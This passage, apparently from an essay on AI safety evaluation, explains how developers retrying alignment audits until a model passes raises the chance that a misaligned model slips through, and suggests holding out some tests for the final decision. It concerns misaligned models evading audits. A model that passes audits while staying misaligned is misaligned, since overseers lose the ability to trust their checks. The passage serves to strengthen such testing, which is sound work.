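Developers can also make a test less reliable by retrying until a model passes. If a test wrongly passes a misaligned model 5 percent of the time, and a developer adjusts the model and tries again after each failure, the chance of at least one false pass in 20 attempts is 64 percent, assuming the errors are independent. Anthropic acknowledges this problem in its own trial-and-error strategy. It thinks a large and varied set of excellent audits might remain reliable over thousands of attempts, but with only two or three audits, a handful of attempts could let a dangerous model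 through. Assessors could reserve some tests for the final decision, as Chen and colleagues did with an audit that played no part in choosing their methods.
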